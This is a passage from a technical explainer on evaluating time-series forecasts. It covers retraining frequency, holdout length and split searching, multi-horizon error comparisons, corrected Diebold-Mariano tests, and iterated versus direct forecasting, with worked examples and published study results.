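On the M5, retraining made almost no difference. On VN1, several models did better without it, and the error of NHITS was 15% lower. Forecasts of ranges, which shops use to set safety stocks, were more sensitive to retraining. On the M5, the simple network's error on these forecasts was about 5% higher without retraining than with weekly retraining. Zanotti concludes that monthly retraining is a reasonable compromise.

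Zanotti attributes the result partly to stable demand in both datasets and warns that it may not hold elsewhere. The VN1 results deserve extra caution because some models fitted badly, and a model that has learned little loses little accuracy when it is refitted less often. The linear regression's error was around 7.5 at every interval, and two of the neural networks scored exactly 1.960 at all ten.

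Zanotti also found the refitting interval that would have been best for each series, typically three to four weeks on the M5. Those intervals come from the holdout, so a forecaster could not have chosen them in advance.

The savings from retraining less often are clearer than the gains in accuracy. Zanotti estimated the computing cost of a year of daily forecasts for a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores. The average across models was about $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with monthly retraining and $270,000 with none. Switching from weekly to monthly retraining saved 71% for XGBoost but only 31% for the simple neural network, because producing the network's forecasts is expensive even without training.

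*The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) repeated the experiment with averages of two to five of these models. Without any retraining, the errors of these averages rose by less than 2% on the M5 and less than 3% on VN1, and some didn't rise at all. Retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third on the M5 and by nearly half on VN1.

### Old parameters and old data

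Zanotti's study of forecast stability, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, adds 2,557 daily series from the M4 and two traditional methods, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. Both fit a separate model to each series. On the M4 data their scaled errors changed far more than those of the global models:

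| Method | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | Never again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.606 | 2.035 | 5.449 |
| ARIMA | 1.621 | 2.056 | 5.674 |
| Global linear regression | 1.578 | 1.578 | 1.584 |
| NBEATSx (a forecasting network) | 1.625 | 1.475 | 1.498 |
| NHITS | 1.629 | 1.506 | 1.503 |

Exponential smoothing is more accurate than both networks with weekly refitting but less accurate than both with monthly refitting. Zanotti concludes that global models are more robust to infrequent retraining because they learn from many series at once.

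Another measure in the same study suggests a different explanation for much of the gap. It tracks how much the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next, and it is 0.000 for the two traditional methods when they are never refit. An exponential smoothing model with frozen parameters would still revise its forecasts whenever it received a new value, so a change of zero suggests that these models received no new data between refits. If so, their scores in the "never again" column are for forecasts made up to a year earlier. The global models received the latest sales at every origin, so both groups would have old parameters but only the global models would have recent data.

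Results on the other datasets are consistent with this interpretation. Daily sales of individual products have no strong trend, so old forecasts lose less accuracy. Without refitting, the error of exponential smoothing on the M5 rose only from 0.747 to 0.782, and ARIMA's error on VN1 fell from 1.935 to 1.830. Evaluators can avoid the confusion by stating separately how often they give each model new data, estimate its parameters and choose its form.

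### What the refitting schedule does to a record

If the evaluator refits every candidate at each origin, each score measures the performance of a procedure, which includes the model's form, the estimation method, the window and the refitting schedule, rather than of a single set of parameters. The scores are therefore relevant to a forecaster who will go on using the same procedure with parameters yet to be estimated.

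If the evaluator freezes a model's parameters, the model's score depends partly on how old they are. In Zanotti's year-long M5 holdout, a model that was never retrained was about six months old on average, while one retrained weekly was about three days old. Extending the holdout increases the average age, so a frozen model can look worse just because the test was longer. The score also depends on chance error in the single set of parameter estimates, as in McCracken's counterexample.

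A comparison that refits one model and freezes another therefore mixes a difference in method with a difference in the age of the parameter estimates. We can't correct for this by assuming that older estimates are always worse. In the ten-observation example, freezing the slope added 2 points of error to the drift forecast at each step when growth stopped, but made the forecast perfect when growth resumed. The naive forecast has no parameters to go out of date. If an evaluator freezes the other models during a lasting change, the naive forecast will look better than it would against refitted models.

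The simplest way to keep refitting schedules from biasing a comparison is to refit every candidate on the same schedule. This can be unrealistic when one model takes seconds to fit and another takes days. An alternative is to give each model the schedule it would have in use. This compares the two working systems fairly, but it doesn't show which form of model is better. If computing time allows, scoring the faster model on both schedules shows how much of the gap between the models comes from refitting.

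The Canadian study of unemployment and inflation refits its tree-based models at every step but its neural networks only once a quarter, so the networks' parameters are one month old on average. Zanotti's results suggest that such a small difference hardly matters for networks trained on thousands of series. But the Canadian networks are trained on data from a single country, so each new month is a larger share of the evidence, and the holdout includes the inflation surge after the pandemic. A lag of a month or two could matter more there, and rerunning the tree-based models on the networks' schedule would show whether it does.

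## How long the holdout should be

After choosing a refitting schedule, the evaluator has to decide where the holdout starts. An earlier start gives more errors to average but leaves less data for the first fit, so the earliest forecasts come from less well-estimated parameters. Clark and McCracken found little advice on the best split, and many researchers simply reserve a round number of years.

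The constant-plus-noise series gives a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose there are 100 observations, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the model forecasts with the average of the observations so far:

| First window (R) | Holdout (P) | Expected MSFE | Standard error of the MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.026 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.014 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.011 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.011 | 0.45 |

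Starting after 10 observations instead of 90 raises the expected MSFE by only 0.015, while the standard error falls by two thirds. The choice is harder for larger models. In a regression with 20 coefficients, estimation error adds at least 20 times as much to the expected MSFE, and ten observations are too few to fit the model. In short series, both an early and a late start can be bad. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) avoids the choice with a form of cross-validation, leaving out one year at a time and fitting the model to all the others.

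### Break-even lengths

A longer holdout can also change which method wins. The holdout in the ten-observation series has three ordinary periods and one drop. Suppose that the steady rise had begun earlier, so that the evaluator could include any number k of ordinary periods before the drop. At one step, the naive error is 2 in each ordinary period and 8 at the drop. The drift error is 0 in each ordinary period and 10 at the drop. The averages are therefore

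$$\mathrm{MAFE}_{\text{naive}}=\frac{2k+8}{k+1},\qquad \mathrm{MAFE}_{\text{drift}}=\frac{10}{k+1},$$

and drift has the lower MAFE once k exceeds 1. For MSFE the totals are 4k + 64 and 100, so drift needs k to exceed 9.

| Ordinary periods (k) | Holdout (P) | MAFE, naive | MAFE, drift | MSFE, naive | MSFE, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 34 | 50 |
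| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 19 | 25 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.6 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 | 20 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |

With one observation in the holdout, the naive forecast has the lower MAFE and MSFE. With three to nine, drift has the lower MAFE and the naive forecast has the lower MSFE. With eleven or more, drift has the lower error on both measures.

If the series normally rises by g per period and the naive forecast misses the drop by D, drift needs more than 1 + 2D/g ordinary periods to have the lower MSFE. With g = 2, a drop of 20 instead of 8 would raise this break-even from 9 to 21 periods. The MAFE break-even is 1 period whatever the size of the drop.

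None of these holdouts is wrong, but drops look more common in a shorter one. The same drop gives a rate of one in two periods with a holdout of two observations, and one in 20 with a holdout of 20. An evaluator who has seen only one drop can't tell which rate will apply in the future.

### Why tests favour long holdouts

Clark and McCracken suggest making P/R at least 1 "and perhaps much higher". The argument concerns power. For tests covered by West's theory, power rises with

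$$\Lambda=\frac{P}{T}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{\Omega},$$

where δ measures the size of the true difference in accuracy and Ω is West's variance. If the evaluator compares the squared errors of two non-nested least-squares regressions, Ω doesn't depend on the split. Λ is then proportional to the holdout's share of the data. Suppose δ²/Ω is 9. A 5% test detects the difference about 27% of the time if the holdout is a fifth of the sample, 56% if it is half and 77% if it is four fifths.

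In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) find that tests comparing nested models have the most power when the sample is split early, which leaves a long holdout. The equivalence they show between out-of-sample tests and Wald statistics implies the same.

The rule can fail when estimation error affects the test. Suppose an evaluator estimates the mean of a series once, from the first R observations, and tests whether the P later forecast errors average zero. With a noise variance of 1, the variance of the average error is 1/P + 1/R. With 100 observations, this is smallest for an even split, at 0.04, compared with 0.0625 for a first window of 20. Under an expanding window, the best split in such cases depends on quantities the evaluator doesn't know. Estimating them takes a preliminary replay, and Clark and McCracken warn that the usual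 cut-offs may not be valid after that.

Long holdouts also make false alarms more likely in small samples, because the first forecasts are based on few observations. Clark and McCracken describe a correction by Giacomini and Rossi that subtracts an estimate of the resulting bias from the test statistic.

The rule concerns population-level accuracy, which creates another difficulty for forecasters. In the constant-plus-noise series with μ = 0.1 and 200 observations, a holdout that starts after 20 observations gives an expected MSFE of 1.013 for the model that estimates the mean and 1.010 for the model that always forecasts zero. If the holdout starts after 150, the figures are 1.006 and 1.010. At origin 200 the model that estimates the mean is the better choice, but the long holdout includes its errors from when it had much less data. In practice, differences this small would be hidden by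 chance variation, but the same effect is larger for models with many parameters.

Evaluators who tune settings need a holdout long enough for two periods, one for tuning and one for testing. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) uses an expanding window with forecasts from January 1980. It uses outcomes up to December 1999 to choose the settings and the next 25 years, up to December 2024, for testing.

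### Trying many splits

Since there is no agreed split, a researcher can try several and report the best. Hansen and Timmermann calculated how much this matters. They considered a useless predictor, an expanding window and every split whose first window takes up between 10% and 90% of the sample. The researcher tests at each split and reports the smallest p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if the predictor is useless. These are the resulting rates of false alarms:

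| Nominal level | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

When a predictor is useless, the smallest p-value is most likely to come from a short holdout, with between 10% and 20% of the data left for testing. Searching only those splits gives false alarms more than 10% of the time. A likely reason is that neighbouring short holdouts share less of their data. Cutting a holdout from 20% of the sample to 10% removes half of its forecasts, while cutting it from 90% to 80% removes only a ninth, so the p-value can change more by chance when the holdout is short. When a predictor has a strong real effect, the smallest p-value tends to come from an early split, which leaves a long holdout.

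A correction has to make results from different splits comparable. The statistic D, the sum of the squared-loss differentials divided by the noise variance, isn't comparable as it stands. Hansen and Timmermann prove that for one useless predictor and noise of constant variance, D behaves in large samples like

$$\sqrt{1-R/T}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)-\ln(T/R),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. With a first window of 10% of the sample, D is centred on −2.3 and varies widely. With 90%, it is centred on −0.1 and varies a third as much. The largest D across splits would therefore give some splits far more influence than others.

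They convert each D into a p-value, take the smallest, and compare it with a stricter cut-off. For a true 5% test, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% with one extra predictor and below 1.1% with two. For three or more they report a cut-off below 0.1%, which doesn't fit their simulations. With five extra predictors, a search at the 1% level gives false alarms only 5.5% of the time, so the cut-off should be just under 1%.

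They applied the correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2010. The benchmark forecast was the average return so far, and the competing model added one predictor. When that predictor was the default spread, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, holdouts starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s often gave p-values below 5% or 10%, but holdouts starting earlier or later did not. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rose above 10% after the correction. With the dividend yield as the predictor, the smallest p-value was below 0.1%, and the evidence remained significant after the correction.

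Their other application was monthly US inflation from 1960 to 2007. They compared a model using the last two values of inflation with one that added four summary measures of 131 economic series. A researcher who started the holdout after 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its policy, could easily have concluded that the extra information helped. The smallest p-value was about 2%, which was not significant at 5% after the correction. On data from 1983 onwards, the smallest was 3.5%, which was not significant even at 10% after the correction.

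The correction assumes the worst case, in which a researcher tried every split. Clark and McCracken suspect that most people try only a few. But Hansen and Timmermann point out that a whole field can search collectively if each researcher picks a start date that worked for someone else.

An evaluator who can wait for new data could avoid fixing the holdout length in advance. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, update the evidence for one method over another after each outcome and stop when it crosses a boundary. The boundary is set beforehand from the error rates the evaluator will accept, so checking the results repeatedly doesn't raise the false alarm rate as it would with an ordinary test.

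### Window sizes and exchange rates

*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) examines how searching over window sizes affects several kinds of test and estimation scheme. In simulations with 200 observations, a researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and reported the most significant result had false alarms between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time, depending on the test. Trying only five sizes still produced false alarms more than 13% of the time.

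They are equally concerned that researchers who try one arbitrary window size will miss a real effect. If a predictor works for only part of the sample, a single window may be too long or too short to detect it. Their tests compute the statistic for all window sizes between 15% and 85% of the sample, take either the largest value or the average, and use critical values that allow for the search.

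They applied these tests to exchange rates, for which earlier monthly studies had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. The benchmark was the naive forecast, which is hard to beat for currencies. With a rolling window of 120 months, a model based on interest-rate differences beat it significantly for Canada and Italy, and a model based on inflation and output did so for Canada and the United Kingdom. The tests that cover all window sizes gave much more evidence for the economic models, mostly at short windows.

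A corrected search can therefore strengthen a finding as well as overturn it. But Rossi and Inoue think the short rolling windows did well because the relationships changed over time, so the exchange-rate result is little help in choosing the best holdout for an expanding window.

### Stock returns and the starting date

The equity premium, the return on shares above the return on a safe asset, has produced the longest argument over starting dates. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tested 21 predictors on US monthly data, which for most of the standard predictors ran from 1926 to 2010. For every split between 5% and 95% of the sample, they compared each predictor with the average premium so far, using the Clark-West adjustment. The results depended heavily on the start date:

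| Predictor | Holdout start dates that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | Up to the start of the 1970s |
| Long-term bond return | Mid-1950s to mid-1970s |
| Default yield spread | Mid-1950s to mid-1960s |
| Book-to-market ratio | Up to about 1950, and briefly around 2000 |
| Dividend-price ratio | Up to about 1973, and the late 1990s to about 2002 |

A researcher would have recommended the Treasury bill rate as a predictor with a holdout starting in 1960, but rejected it with one starting in 1980. For most start dates, the dividend-price ratio had a higher MSFE than the simple average, even where it passed the Clark-West test.

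Kolev and Karapandza recommend plotting the result for every split. They also test the mean and the maximum of the statistics across splits, using cut-offs they find by simulation. In simulated data resembling the dividend-price ratio, with 1,200 observations, Rossi and Inoue's published cut-offs for a 5% test gave false alarms 9.8% of the time for the mean and 13.3% for the maximum. Those cut-offs don't allow for how slowly the ratio moves or how closely its changes are tied to returns.

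After they removed the dependence on the start date, their results broadly matched those of ordinary full-sample tests. No predictor that was insignificant at the 10% level on the full sample became significant. This supports the view that much of the disagreement between full-sample and out-of-sample studies comes from the choice of split.

Researchers can test a predictor on new data that did not exist when they chose it. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, extended the samples to the end of 2021 and retested 29 predictors that researchers had proposed since 2008. More than a third were no longer significant even on the full sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample.

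### The cumulative loss-difference plot

One simple graph can replace many separate tests of the split. The evaluator adds up the loss differentials date by date and plots the running total. Welch and Goyal popularised the graph in their 2008 study of the equity premium. If the differential is the naive loss minus the drift loss, the line rises whenever drift does better and falls whenever it does worse. For the one-step forecasts in the ten-observation series, the running totals are:

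| Target | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | −24 | 4 |

Drift gains steadily for three periods. In the next period it loses three times that gain on squared loss, but on absolute loss it keeps two thirds of its lead. Many patterns of errors could produce an MSFE of 25 against 19, but the plot clearly shows that a single observation decided the result.

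The graph also covers every later start date, because under an expanding window the forecast from a given origin is the same wherever the holdout begins. The total for a later start is the line's final height minus its height just before that start. For a holdout of the last two observations, the squared-loss total is −24 − 8 = −32 and the absolute-loss total is 4 − 4 = 0, which is the tie at k = 1 in the break-even table. If the line climbs throughout the sample, drift would have won from any start date, but if it has one steep climb and little other movement, drift's lead depends on including that episode.

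The evidence for a predictor can depend on whether the holdout includes a particular episode, and Hansen and Timmermann's default spread is probably an example. The evidence for the default spread grew stronger once the holdout reached back to the early 1970s, which they connect with the first oil shock.

People can easily read too much into the line, because a running total of pure chance also drifts up and down for long stretches. In the example, the final squared-loss total of −24 is unremarkable given the Diebold-Mariano statistic of −0.69. Choosing a start date after seeing the graph amounts to searching over start dates, so it needs the same correction as any other search.

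### More forecasts from the same history

Placing the forecast origins closer together also gives more errors to average. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on traffic data from the payment company Alipay, moves the origin one step at a time. GIFT-Eval, a widely used leaderboard for pretrained models, uses windows that don't overlap and stops at 20 per series. *QuitoBench* tests each hourly series over 552 hours, so a 48-hour horizon gives 505 windows, compared with 11 if they didn't overlap. The average is steadier because it no longer depends on the hour at which each window begins, but all 505 windows come from the same 23 days.

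Adding series has a similar limit if they come from one source. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated the smallest difference that can be reliably detected on several leaderboards. GIFT-Eval ranks 128 entries on 97 tasks, but the tasks come from only 28 datasets, and results within a dataset tend to move together. Two entries must differ by about 6.8 places in average rank to be reliably separated. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten is 0.91 places, and detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. On another leaderboard, BOOM, all nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten can be separated if each of its 2,554 series counts as independent, but only five can if the series are grouped into 23 domains.

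Even when average errors are stable, the method with the lowest average may not be the most accurate in the next window. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) ranked alternative forecasts from one pretrained model by their past accuracy and compared the rankings with later results. The median rank correlation was 0.63 when results were averaged over many forecast windows and 0.25 for a single window. More past windows make the average ranking more reliable, but the next window may come from a period when a different method does best.

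## What changes between one, two and three steps ahead

In the ten-observation example, the naive forecast has a MAFE of 3.5 at one step, 4.67 at two steps and 5 at three. Error usually grows as forecasts reach further ahead, but the horizons also differ in other ways that can change an average error and sometimes the order of two methods. They have different targets, the longer ones provide less independent evidence, and many methods build their long forecasts differently from their short ones.

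### Different targets at each horizon

The one-step targets are observations 7 to 10, and the three-step targets are observations 9 and 10. The fall at observation 10 is therefore one of four one-step targets but one of two three-step targets.

An evaluator can remove this difference by keeping only common targets, which are the observations that forecasts reach at every horizon. Here these are 9 and 10. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep only common origins, from which forecasts at every horizon stay within the data. Here these are 6 and 7. The MAFEs come out quite differently:

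| Forecasts included | Method | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available | Naive | 3.5 | 4.67 | 5 |
| All available | Drift | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Common targets | Naive | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Common targets | Drift | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Common origins | Naive | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Common origins | Drift | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On the common targets, the naive forecast's absolute errors are 2 and 8 at one step, 4 and 6 at two steps, and 6 and 4 at three. Their mean is 5 at every horizon, so the rise from 3.5 to 5 came entirely from the change of targets. Drift's lead at one and two steps also disappears, because it came from observations 7 and 8. With common origins, drift seems to fail suddenly between two and three steps only because the targets of its shorter forecasts all come before the fall.

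Common targets are better for measuring how much accuracy a user loses by forecasting the same outcome earlier, as when a shop must order three months ahead instead of one. Common origins suit someone who publishes forecasts for all horizons on each date, but an unusual event can then fall among the targets for some horizons and not others. Comparing two methods at a single horizon requires neither restriction, as long as both methods forecast the same targets.

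The Canadian study, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, scores every model on the same dates at each horizon, but the dates differ between horizons. Its scores allow a fair comparison of models at twelve months, but not of six-month errors with twelve-month errors, because the holdout includes both the inflation surge and the fall that followed.

Both restrictions leave P − H + 1 forecasts at every horizon, where H is the longest horizon. With a holdout of 300 months and forecasts up to 24 months ahead, 277 remain, so little is lost. With a ten-year holdout and forecasts up to ten years ahead, as in Shang and Jiménez-Varón, keeping only the target years common to all horizons would leave just 2023. An evaluator in that position can report all available forecasts, but should not read much into how the error grows with the horizon.

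### Overlapping errors

A multi-step error includes every unpredicted change between the origin and the target. For the naive forecast, the error at horizon h is the sum of the h changes after the origin. The three-step error is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 from origin 6 and 2 + 2 − 8 = −4 from origin 7. These two errors share two of their three changes. If the series had continued, the fall of 8 would have been part of one error at one step, two at two steps and three at three steps.

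A count of forecasts therefore overstates the evidence at long horizons. Suppose that the series is a random walk with normally distributed changes. The correlation between two h-step naive errors whose origins are j steps apart is (h − j)/h, and the correlation between their squares is the square of that. The variance of the MSFE is then larger than it would be with independent errors by a factor of about

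$$1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)^2.$$

The factor is 1 at one step ahead, 2.1 at three steps and 8.0 at twelve, so 120 monthly forecasts are equivalent to about 57 independent ones at three steps and 15 at twelve.

The Diebold-Mariano test allows for the overlap by adding autocovariances, which measure how loss differentials at different dates move together. When forecasts make the best use of the available information, errors from origins h or more steps apart share no surprises, so h − 1 autocovariances are enough. With n = P − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h,

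$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(d_{i-j}-\bar d).$$

The small-sample correction of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies this statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{(n-h)(n-h+1)}}{n}.$$

In the running example, n is 4, 3 and 2 at the three horizons, and the factor is 0.87, 0.47 and 0.

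At two steps, the squared-loss differentials (naive minus drift) are 16, 16 and −64, and average −10.7. The variance term is 1,422 and the autocovariance is −237, so $\hat\omega^2$ is 1,422 + 2(−237) = 948. The statistic is −0.60 before the correction and −0.28 after it. The 5% cut-off, from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, is 4.30.

At three steps the differentials are 36 and −84, which lie 60 above and 60 below their average. The variance is 3,600 and the autocovariance is −1,800, so $\hat\omega^2$ is exactly zero and the test statistic cannot be computed. This would happen with any two numbers, because deviations from an average sum to zero, which makes the variance plus twice all the autocovariances zero. The formula works only if there are more forecasts than steps, so the holdout must have at least 2h observations. With a ten-year holdout, the test cannot be applied to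 a single annual series more than five years ahead.

### How reliable the corrected tests are

A test can also be unreliable when the formula gives an answer. Clark and McCracken simulated 5,000 samples resembling US inflation and a business cycle index. They used an expanding window that started at 120 observations and made the same number of forecasts at each horizon. The larger model contained a useless predictor, so a 10% test should have favoured it 10% of the time.

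The test used the Clark-West adjustment for nested models and the common Newey-West variance estimator, which gives less weight to longer lags. With 40 forecasts, it favoured the larger model 13.9% of the time at four steps ahead and 18.3% at eight. With 80 forecasts, the rates fell to 11.1% and 12.5%.

Adding three useless predictors instead of one made the problem worse, but a different variance estimate reduced it. With 40 forecasts, the rates were:

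| Variance estimate | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| h − 1 autocovariances with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 11.2% | 15.7% |
| Quadratic spectral, with the number of lags chosen from the data | 9.2% | 12.2% |

Cut-offs from simulated series never gave a rate above 12%. They take more computing, but the choice of variance estimate then matters much less.

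The formula with h − 1 autocovariances can also give a negative variance estimate, in which case the test statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this is common in short records. At six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in about 20% of simulated samples with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of those with eight.

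They also copied the dimensions of a published study of euro-area inflation, which used an expanding window on quarterly data and had 29 forecasts one year ahead, 25 two years ahead and 21 three years ahead. Negative variances were rare at one year but occurred about 15% of the time at two years and 33% at three.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the difference between the methods automatically significant. In tests at the 10% level, this produced false alarms almost half the time in the worst cases. Counting negative estimates as no evidence of a difference lowered the worst rate to about 16%.

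The best multi-step results came from a test by Coroneo and Iacone. It estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the loss differentials, so the estimate is always positive. It also uses larger cut-offs, such as 2.78 instead of 1.96 for a 5% test with 21 forecasts. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 12% except with eight forecasts and strongly correlated errors. For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the ordinary corrected test because it detects real differences more often.

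Shin and Schor recommend newer tests known as fixed-smoothing tests, such as Coroneo and Iacone's, for short samples. These tests use wider cut-offs to allow for error in the estimated variance. Shin and Schor simulated 75 forecasts at twelve steps ahead with a 5% test. The original Diebold-Mariano test gave false alarms 16.0% of the time, the version with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction 10.8%, and a fixed-smoothing test called fixed-b 5.2%. The fixed-b statistic gave 11.8% when compared with the usual cut-off of 1.96 instead of about 2.44, so the improvement depends on the wider cut-off.

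The horizon also affected their comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast. From 1987 to 1996, the survey was significantly more accurate for the current quarter at the 5% level under the ordinary test and two fixed-smoothing tests. Four quarters ahead, the ordinary statistic was large, at 3.35, but both fixed-smoothing tests were significant only at the 10% level.

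Wider cut-offs prevent false alarms, but they don't help a test detect real differences in accuracy when there are few forecasts. When Shin and Schor gave the two methods different accuracy and adjusted every test to the same false-alarm rate, every test detected the difference less than 8% of the time with 75 forecasts at twelve steps. With 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-b test detected it 63% of the time. An insignificant result at a long horizon is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally accurate.

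### Iterated and direct forecasts

The drift forecast is an iterated forecast, because at three steps it adds the average past one-step change three times. A direct version would average the past three-step changes and add that average once.

The two versions agree throughout the holdout, because every change before the last one is 2. They would first differ at origin 10, where the iterated version forecasts a rise of 3 × 8/9 = 2.67 over the next three steps. Six of the seven three-step changes in the data are rises of 6 and one is a fall of 4, so the direct version forecasts a rise of 32/7 = 4.57. The iterated version gives equal weight to all nine one-step changes. The direct version counts most of the earlier changes two or three times, because the three-step changes overlap, but counts the last change only once.

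Neither strategy is always better. If the one-step model is right, iteration is more accurate because it uses the data more efficiently. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus noise with variance 1, and the forecaster estimates the relationship from 100 observations. Estimation error then adds about 0.010 to the two-step MSFE of the iterated forecast and 0.0175 to that of the direct forecast, out of a total of about 1.25 for each.

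If the one-step model is wrong, iterating it carries the error into later steps. Suppose instead that each value is the sum of the latest random shock and the one before it. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, but values two steps apart have none. Regressing each value on the last one gives a coefficient of about 0.5, so the iterated two-step forecast is about a quarter of the last value. A direct model, which regresses each value on the one two steps earlier, would have a coefficient near zero. The iterated forecast's MSFE is 6% higher than the direct forecast's, however much data there is.

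Because simple models are rarely exactly right, theorists tended to recommend direct forecasts. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this advice on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They used an expanding window to forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, starting in January 1979 for most series. Their models predicted each series from its own past, using four lags, twelve lags or a number chosen again at each forecast origin.

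Iterated forecasts usually had lower MSFE than direct forecasts, especially when AIC chose the number of lags. The gains were modest but grew with the horizon, as expected if the two methods differ mainly in estimation error, because a direct model loses one training pair for every extra step ahead.

The exceptions were wages, prices and money, for which direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts from models with few lags but not from models with many. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that these series depend on many of their own past values. A one-step model with few lags is therefore wrong in much the same way as in the example with two shocks, and adding lags corrects it.

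Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, used the same 170 series and confirmed that, among forecasts based on a series' own past, iterated ones were best, particularly at long horizons. They noted that overlap makes the errors in the training data correlated, which affects the fitting of direct models as well as the testing. A version of AIC that allows for this correlation, and an estimation method that splits the data into non-overlapping sets, improved the direct forecasts in most cases. Direct forecasts can therefore do worse than iterated ones partly because of how forecasters usually estimate them.

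If one model iterates and its rival forecasts directly, a difference in their errors at twelve months may come from the strategy instead of the model. Running at least one of the models both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the strategy. The direct strategy is most disadvantaged at the earliest origins of an expanding window, so a long holdout that starts early will tend to favour iteration.

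### Separate horizons, averages and joint tests

Most studies report each horizon separately. *MACROCAST* (2026), for example, compares models with a simple benchmark on each economic series at 13 horizons, from the current month to twelve months ahead. It runs a corrected Diebold-Mariano test for every combination of series, model and horizon, and describes the results as a rough gauge. Users can look up the horizon they need, but, as with searching through predictors, running 13 tests at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm more than 5% of the time.

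*Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2018) shows how confusing it can be to compare forecasts separately at each horizon. It compares iterated and direct forecasts of US production workers' earnings at every horizon from 2 to 24 months. Direct forecasts did better at most horizons, but only six of the 23 differences were significant, and six of the others favoured iteration. An evaluator could support either strategy by choosing which horizons to report.

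Averaging errors over horizons gives a single figure that depends on the weights. In the running example, the three MAFEs average 4.39 for the naive forecast and 3.61 for drift, which doesn't show the tie at three steps. Pooling all nine forecasts gives lower figures, 4.22 and 3.33, because more of the forecasts are one step ahead. With squared errors, the longest horizons tend to dominate. The naive forecast's MSFE on a random walk grows in proportion to the horizon, so in an average over twelve horizons, the last six account for 73% of the total. Dividing each horizon's error by a benchmark's error at the same horizon before averaging avoids this.

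Quaedvlieg proposes two tests that cover all the horizons jointly. The stricter one checks whether one method is better at every horizon. It compares the smallest Diebold-Mariano statistic across the horizons with a cut-off computed from resampled blocks of the data. The cut-off can be negative, because even the better method will probably fall behind at some horizon by chance. The other test checks whether a weighted average of the loss differentials favours one method, so a good result at one horizon can make up for a bad one at another. Both tests need the same targets at every horizon.

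He applied them to the data of Marcellino and colleagues, with a rolling window of 120 months. Testing each horizon separately gave unstable results. With twelve lags, the separate tests favoured iterated forecasts for over 40% of the series at 11 months but for under 30% at 13 months. Over the full range of horizons, the average test favoured iteration for between 40% and 60% of the series, depending on how he chose the lags, and the stricter test did so for about 20%. For the ratio of retail inventories to sales, the separate tests were significant at only four horizons, but both joint tests favoured iteration because it was more accurate at every horizon except the last.

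Testing more horizons together doesn't always make it easier to detect a difference between two methods. Quaedvlieg found that if the average gap between the methods stays constant while its variance grows with the horizon, a test over 20 horizons can detect the difference less than half as often as a test at one. Errors at different horizons also share the same shocks, so doubling the number of horizons adds much less information than doubling the holdout.

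The bigger limitation is that the theory behind both tests, like Giacomini and White's theory, excludes the expanding window. An evaluator can repeat the comparison with a rolling window, as Quaedvlieg did, but this changes the forecasts as well as the test.

### Best at one month, worst at twelve

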